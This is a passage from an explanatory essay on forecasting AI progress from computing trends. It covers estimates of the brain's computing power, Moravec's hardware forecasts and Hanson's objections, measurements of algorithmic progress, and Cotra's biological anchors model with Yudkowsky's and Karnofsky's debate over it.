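| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ | 7 to 10 years |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 to 11 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper bound for simulating a personality | 10¹⁹ | 17 to 25 years |
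| Carlsmith, 2020 | Under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 23 to 35 years |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because each person counted different things as an operation. Moravec counted the instructions in a program that does the retina's job. Sandberg counted signals in the brain and assumed that each was equivalent to one instruction. Kurzweil's 1999 figure also depends on how often the connections between neurons are active. He assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection, but Carlsmith argued that the brain doesn't have enough energy for neurons to fire nearly that often.

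Estimating a machine's speed by counting its components can give a badly wrong answer when nobody knows how the machine works. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, an Nvidia AI chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An estimate for the brain based on synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if important processing happens inside neurons.

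The amount of biological detail affects the estimate even more. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. A model that treats neurons as populations would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10⁴³. In their informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most respondents expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

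Neuroscientists can't yet say which details are safe to leave out of a brain simulation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

The highest estimates are the least relevant to forecasting AI, because they describe the computation needed to copy a brain's biology. A machine only has to do the same tasks, and it may be able to do them with less computation. This is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates, but not to choose any particular one.

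### What Moravec's 1988 book predicted

Moravec had already made a similar forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Commentators disagree about whether its date was 2010, 2028 or 2030, and all three have some basis in the book. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

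The 2028 date comes from his expectation of "human equivalence" within 40 years, though it's less clear what he meant by that phrase. A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council website applies it to machines that can reason and perceive as well as people do, but the book's cost calculations support a date only for the hardware.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec recalled the forecast slightly differently, saying he had predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. He also explained that his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between his 1988 and 1998 books because he had switched from scaling the retina by neuron count to scaling it by volume. The predicted date barely changed, because the cost of computing was falling faster in his newer data than before.

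The supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and the system ran at over 10 trillion operations per second.

### Checking the forecasts against real chips

Moravec's 1998 target of 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. According to Carlsmith, a V100 cost around $10,000 in 2020 and could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ instructions per second. That matched the 1988 book's target ten years early, but was a tenth of the 1998 target.

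At growth of 33% to 49% a year, price-performance takes six to eight years to improve tenfold, so it would reach Moravec's 1998 target between 2026 and 2028. Adjusting for inflation since 1998 brings the date forward by a year or two. Moravec's forecast for computing speed, made more than 20 years in advance, was therefore about right.

However, the conversion from instructions to FLOP overstates the chip's performance. Moravec based his MIPS ratings on benchmarks that test memory access as well as calculation, whereas the V100's figure is a peak speed for the arithmetic it does best. Deep Blue had a similar gap, since it performed at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 at anything else. If matching one of Moravec's instructions took ten FLOP of peak speed, the date would be another six to eight years later, in the 2030s.

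Moravec's forecast was much less accurate about memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, so a matching computer would need 100 million megabytes. This suited his argument, because computers had usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. But at $3 per gigabyte, the price Asterisk gave for ordinary DRAM, that much memory would cost $300,000. Disks are far cheaper, but too slow for a machine meant to go through its whole memory in about a second. The $1,000 computer of the 2020s may be as fast as Moravec wanted, but it has far less memory than he thought necessary. It is unclear how much this matters, since one byte per synapse was also a rough guess.

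### What matching hardware would establish

If a cheap computer matched the brain in speed, memory and every other respect, it could run a program as capable as a person. Someone would still have to create that program, and knowing about the hardware would not help predict when they would do so.

In 2020, ten V100s provided Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of his mechanistic range. Nobody then had software that could make either system as capable as a person. Wlodzislaw Duch, another contributor to the peer commentary, had warned in 1998 that speed was "just one necessary condition". He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second and had produced little. Moravec expected software to keep up because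 he believed hardware determined the pace of AI research, a claim Hanson disputed.

Training such a program would also take far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had partly foreseen this, and suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. But his date was for the computer that runs the finished program. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith, later used Carlsmith's brain estimates to forecast the cost of training.

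A computer may not need to match the brain to do a particular job. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would do. Moravec rated people's ability to do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is why even the earliest computers beat them at arithmetic. Deep Blue won at chess with a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain. Machines can therefore overtake people at some tasks decades before the hardware matches a brain, while other tasks may require software that isn't developed until long afterwards.

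## How far software progress depends on hardware

A forecaster needs little more than the hardware trend if computing power determines how fast AI research advances, as Moravec believed. But if a lack of ideas or data holds back good software, a forecast can be right about hardware and still be wrong by decades about when AI will reach a given capability.

### Moravec's evidence from robot vision

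Moravec's best evidence came from his own field. After thirty years of research on computer vision, Moravec could rank its tasks by the computing power they needed:

| Computing power | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow fairly unpredictable features, such as roads |
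| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly extrapolated from programs that took about an hour to do the job on 10-MIPS machines. Programs that read printed text improved in a similar way. At 10 MIPS they relied on features programmers had designed by hand, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. More computing power therefore let researchers write new kinds of software, as well as run the old kind faster.

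Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines as money became scarce and research groups multiplied. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across country. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout the thirty years when the rest of the field made little progress.

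Moravec recalled in 2004 that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. In Moravec's account, McCarthy joked that these would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson made two objections in the 1998 peer commentary. He first asked whose computer AI progress was supposed to depend on. If progress follows the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it follows the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that nobody had a fast one before 1990, but Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors.

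In 1992 Moravec himself tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto 4,096 of the processors in one of these machines, but communication delays limited it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation. He added that AI researchers had never had enough money for a proper supercomputer.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought processing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program contained. Progress in Moravec's fields would naturally track hardware, but that was no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

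Moravec replied that these researchers were mistaken in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge, and Moravec did not answer directly. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

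He then offered a simple model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With a thousand researchers at one workstation each, closing the gap takes 20 doublings, as in his forecast, so AI arrives in year 20. If the funder fires half the researchers and doubles the computing power of the rest, it arrives in year 19. It arrives in year 17 with 125 researchers, and in year 14 with ten, each using a $10 million machine.

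In this model, having fewer researchers can only bring the date forward. Moravec added the condition that those who remain must still make all the necessary discoveries in time. He doubted that ten people could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and take a lot of trial and error. Hanson replied that this condition was what needed modelling. He wanted a production function, an equation for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with a given amount of computing power will produce each year. Without one, the model can't show whether hardware is the bottleneck, because it assumes that it is. Hanson also pointed out that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

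### Compute's share of progress

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, is the best-known later argument for Moravec's side. Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods that use computation had beaten all others by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs to improve them. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it. Sutton gave the example of chess, where researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program using massive search defeated Kasparov. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the methods that keep winning.

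Sutton's lesson is good advice about which methods to work on, but we can't use it to predict when AI capabilities will arrive, because somebody still has to invent a general method before more hardware can improve it.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how much performance improved with computing power in five fields. For chess and Go, it measured performance in Elo rating points. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them.

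| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather prediction | A third of a degree in three-day forecasts |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

In all five fields, each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount of performance, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power. At constant computing power, BP's drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year because the easy wells were running out. By these figures, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year just to keep that rate level.

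Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, including 88% in chess. These percentages don't show how much progress there would have been without better software. Chess programs gained both faster machines and better methods between 1957 and 2019, and when two causes rise together, a correlation with one tends to include the effect of the other. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with far more computing power. Software must have contributed much more to chess than the remaining 12% suggests.

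### Why a chip trend fits software poorly

Nobody can schedule the discovery of a new method the way chip companies plan new generations of chips years in advance. This is an objection to forecasting AI from hardware trends, and the history of language models supports it fairly well. Designers of these models long relied on the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another directly, and nearly all large language models now use it. Another major improvement came in 2022, when researchers found a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly divides recent history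 into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes steadier progress. He writes, as quoted in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that companies regularly find improvements that save compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Small improvements may arrive regularly enough to extrapolate, but the rare large ones, which can make up much of the total savings, do not.

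Speed also has no fixed relationship to competence. A tenfold increase in computing power brought almost the same number of Elo points in chess and Go, but AlphaGo needed roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue to beat one of the best human players. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go, but a computer did so 19 years later. Language models are more predictable than these games suggest, because their errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows. But different designs have different curves, and a smaller error doesn't translate directly into a particular skill.

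Hanson's suspicion that knowledge could be the limit has held up well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

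The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to pick out the text that most improves a model. Careful selection probably helps small models most, since they have little capacity to spare for bad text, so its benefit may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han also warn that most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much more filtering can help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such limits would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it. Moravec was partly right about knowledge too, because a language model needs a huge amount of computing power to learn from all that text.

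Abilities also improve unevenly. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec observed that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to computers still being 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as a flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

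Language models fit this picture only partly. They learned to hold a fluent conversation before robots could do ordinary housework, and early models failed at some multiplication problems that a pocket calculator could solve. This is probably partly because the internet contains a huge amount of written conversation and much less data detailing how people move their hands. If so, the order in which abilities arrive depends on what people have recorded as well as on computing power, and different abilities will reach human level at different times.

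### Measuring algorithmic progress

Forecasters who include software need to measure how fast it improves. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4.

This gain is the multiplier in effective compute. With a gain of 4, a developer who uses 10²⁰ FLOP with the new method should do as well as one who uses 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the old one, but only if the gain is still 4 at the larger scale.

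In an early measurement, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with compute requirements halving roughly every eight months, though a 22,000-fold gain over 11 years works out to a halving every nine months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

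They started with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. They tested the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, the way the model keeps track of word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the schedule for the size of training steps and the algorithm that chooses each step. Most of these components cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and all of them together cut it by a factor of less than 10.

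The separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues measured the changes together, the total gain was only a factor of 7.9. Improvements can overlap, so one that helps a lot on its own may add little to a model that already has the others. Similarly, Patel and Han's separate gains of 12 and 3.7 multiply to about 44, but their combined measurement of 1.57 times a year amounts to only about 15 over six years. A forecaster who multiplies published gains together will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

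Gundlach and colleagues also drew on other studies to account for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. This brought the total to about 76, still roughly 290 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

### Gains that grow with scale

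Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that save more compute as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and measured how their errors in predicting text fell as training compute rose. Text is partly unpredictable, so the error can't go below a certain floor, about 1.9 on their scale. Above that floor, the error followed a power law:

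- Transformer: error above the floor ∝ C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error above the floor ∝ C^(−0.067)

Because the exponents differ slightly, halving the error above the floor takes, by these formulas, about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target error falls. It was 7.9-fold at an error 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

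The 2022 improvement also saves more compute in larger models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their rule is now called Chinchilla, after their own model.

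At a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolation gives a 352-fold gain for moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, and a further 3.7-fold gain for adopting the Chinchilla rule. All the other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

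These totals come from very small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho's 22,000, so the experiments can't rule it out.

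The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers but put little work into large LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. The power laws fit the measured points closely, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

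### How the reference model changes the rate

If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. In a thought experiment from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing until 2025, but keep building larger models. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as great at 2025's scale as at 2018's, researchers who compare against LSTMs will measure a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though the algorithms haven't changed.

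Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year. The series improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary Transformers is always a factor of 2, so by that comparison the annual rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses mixture-of-experts Transformers can't rely on either to predict the next improvement.

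The gains from better algorithms also depend on the developer's compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over roughly a decade. Under Moore's law, hardware improves by a factor of 32 in ten years. Algorithms therefore improved much faster than hardware for the largest developers, but perhaps not for people training small models.

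### Estimates of the current rate

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article by Anson Ho, collects recent estimates of how much the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year. It covers Ho's 2024 study, a 2025 study by Ho and others, one by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues and the experiment by Patel and Han give lower rates.

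| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | Small models trained for the purpose, with old and new recipes and text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | not given per year | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets and compared with LSTMs |
| Ho, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Statistical model of published language models |
| Whitfill, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | Statistical model of published models |
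| Ho, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | Statistical model of published models |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× (median estimate 16×) | 2× to 200× | Published models with similar capability, compared over time |

The estimates at the top of the table hold the most factors constant, but they leave out gains that appear only in large models. Their ranges can also be misleading. Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation of measurement error but not the uncertainty about whether small models are representative. The estimates at the bottom cover the models people use, but their data are poor because developers often don't disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

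Scher chooses a level of capability, finds the models that reached it in different years, and fits a line to their training compute. With only a few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Statistical models smooth out such anomalies but require stronger assumptions. Ho writes that one of his own papers assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

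Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, complicates all the estimates based on published models. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. Most estimates include only the small model's compute, so they show a gain of about 30-fold in training efficiency, even though training DistilBERT required training BERT first. Gains of this kind help developers catch up with an existing model, but they are much less useful for forecasting when the best models will acquire a new ability.

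Some figures that seem to be independent confirmation measure something else. Amodei guessed that improvements were worth a factor of about 4 a year, but he included ways to run models more efficiently on their hardware. A forecaster who multiplies his figure by the growth in computing power may count some gains twice. Another estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, measures how fast the price of using a model falls, which depends more on inference than on training.

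*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise in training language models, offers a rough check. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and a program called nanochat now matches it on one set of tests for $73. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. If these guesses are about right, algorithms and data together improved about 1.7-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's result. But GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, so this is weak evidence about gains in frontier models.

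Epoch AI's article gives a best guess that better software multiplies effective compute by 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as the training behind reasoning models, which the other estimates mostly miss. The range is so wide that the rate is nearly useless for setting a date. With hardware and spending held fixed, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would take ten years at 2 times a year and less than two years at 50 times. Ajeya Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress in her prominent 2020 forecast, which may have made its median date more than a decade too late.

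### If better algorithms need more compute

Forecasts of effective compute usually treat algorithmic progress as a separate factor that would continue even if compute stopped growing. This assumption is wrong if much of the measured progress comes from using the same few methods at larger scales.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute rises 1,000-fold in about two and a half years. If the growth of training compute slowed to the more sustainable 2.5-fold a year, the delay would depend on how far algorithmic progress relies on that growth. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the 1,000-fold rise would take a little under a year longer. If the algorithmic gains came entirely from the growth in compute, they would slow to about 1.9-fold a year, and the rise would take nearly two years longer. If compute stopped growing altogether,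 the rise would take a little over six years in the first case and would never happen in the second.

The second assumption is too pessimistic. Patel and Han's gain of 1.57 times a year came from models with fixed compute budgets, so better data and recipes can help without larger training runs. At that rate alone, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 15 years. Epoch AI also notes in its article that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation.

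Researchers also need compute to discover new methods. They normally test ideas on small models first, but an idea that works there may fail in a large model. They may also discard a method that fails in a small model but would have been valuable at full scale. Slower growth in compute would therefore make important methods harder to find and reduce the benefit of existing ones.

This matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. In the usual model, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of software. Estimates of that return fall on both sides of the threshold, and according to Epoch AI's article, they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. The article concludes that compute would probably hold back such an acceleration.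 Data may be easier for automated researchers to improve, because they could filter text in many ways and test each version on a small model. But nobody has measured the production function that Hanson asked for in 1998 well enough to know how much automated researchers would speed up progress with a fixed supply of chips.

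## The biological anchors forecast and its result

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast the date of advanced AI from trends in compute. Moravec had asked when a cheap computer would match the brain's speed. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as a system that would raise economic growth from 3% a year to around 30%.

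The model treats compute as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's guide to it. The forecast therefore requires estimates of how much compute the training takes and how much a developer can afford. Cotra estimated the first from biology and the second from trends in prices, spending and algorithms.

### Six guesses at the required compute

The six anchors are biological quantities that might resemble the compute needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020.

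The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. But AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Cotra therefore set her median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a later adjustment raised it to 10²⁸.

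Three of the anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain, which does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For these she used the formula

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the FLOP per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. The last two terms give the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her median for this case was a little lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

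The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but it might take months to find out which of two systems is better at learning a new profession. Evolution selected people for their ability to learn, over generations that lasted months or years, so training a machine to learn as well might need similarly long trials. But human raters can judge a system's individual steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. She divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 30 seconds, nine hours and a year.

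The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but allows only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible set of brain connections. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

For the largest anchor, she estimated all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Tiny animals such as nematode worms did most of it. About 10²¹ of them, each doing 10,000 FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, would have done about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

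| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to be right. She also reasoned that if a transformative system were cheap to train, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is the compute used to train AlphaStar, a program that played the video game *StarCraft*, at a cost of about $1 million. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and hardly affected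 the anchors with larger requirements.

### From compute to a probability for each year

Cotra then projected what a developer could afford. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until they had cut it by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

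The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040, cheaper compute and higher spending raise the amount a developer can buy to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10³¹ in 2040, the lowest Cotra allowed for this anchor. The developer is still short by a factor of about six in 2040 and closes the gap around 2044.

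Repeating this for every possible requirement gives a probability for each year, which is the share of the weighted distribution that a developer could afford by then. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, reported the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The overall median is later than 2044 because a third of the weight is on larger requirements. The probability can't go above 90%, because Cotra assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too small, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

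Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody could afford the training. Cotra expected them to be too high for the near future, when a lack of data or testing might hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, when researchers might have found a different method. Although she defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy, her calculation stops once the system can be trained and leaves out the years that firms might need to put it to use.

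### Whether biology says anything about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available compute but know almost nothing about how the compute needed changes as researchers learn more, and he thought this ignorance was enough to ruin the forecast.

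Yudkowsky also gave reasons to think that a machine could manage with less computation than a brain. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a moment takes at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence. It can also imitate parallel work by doing the parts one after another, but a parallel machine can't generally imitate a long sequence. Some jobs that take an enormous amount of computation in a brain may therefore need far less on a chip. He added that the brain's computation uses around half a million times as much energy as physics requires, so it would be surprising if its software were close to perfect.

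These are good reasons to believe that a more efficient design exists, but they don't show when anyone will find it. If nobody does, developers may still have to use the expensive method whose cost Cotra estimated.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had defended the forecast along these lines shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. On his blog, Cold Takes, he had called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and said the method was useful anyway. Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable. Somebody might find a cheaper one first, so her dates are best read as a soft upper limit on when it will arrive.

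Yudkowsky objected that such a limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT's would probably be enough. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, though the gains came partly from new kinds of training and from letting models reason for longer. Nobody has trained a model with anything close to 10³⁴ FLOP, so the disagreement over brain-sized systems remains open.

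Most of Yudkowsky's objections don't apply if the forecast is read as an upper limit, but that reading makes it much less useful, because a limit of 2052 is compatible with transformative AI in 2030 or 2045. Cotra herself treated the dates as a rough central estimate, since the omissions that made them too early seemed to balance those that made them too late. Read this way, the forecast could be too early or too late.

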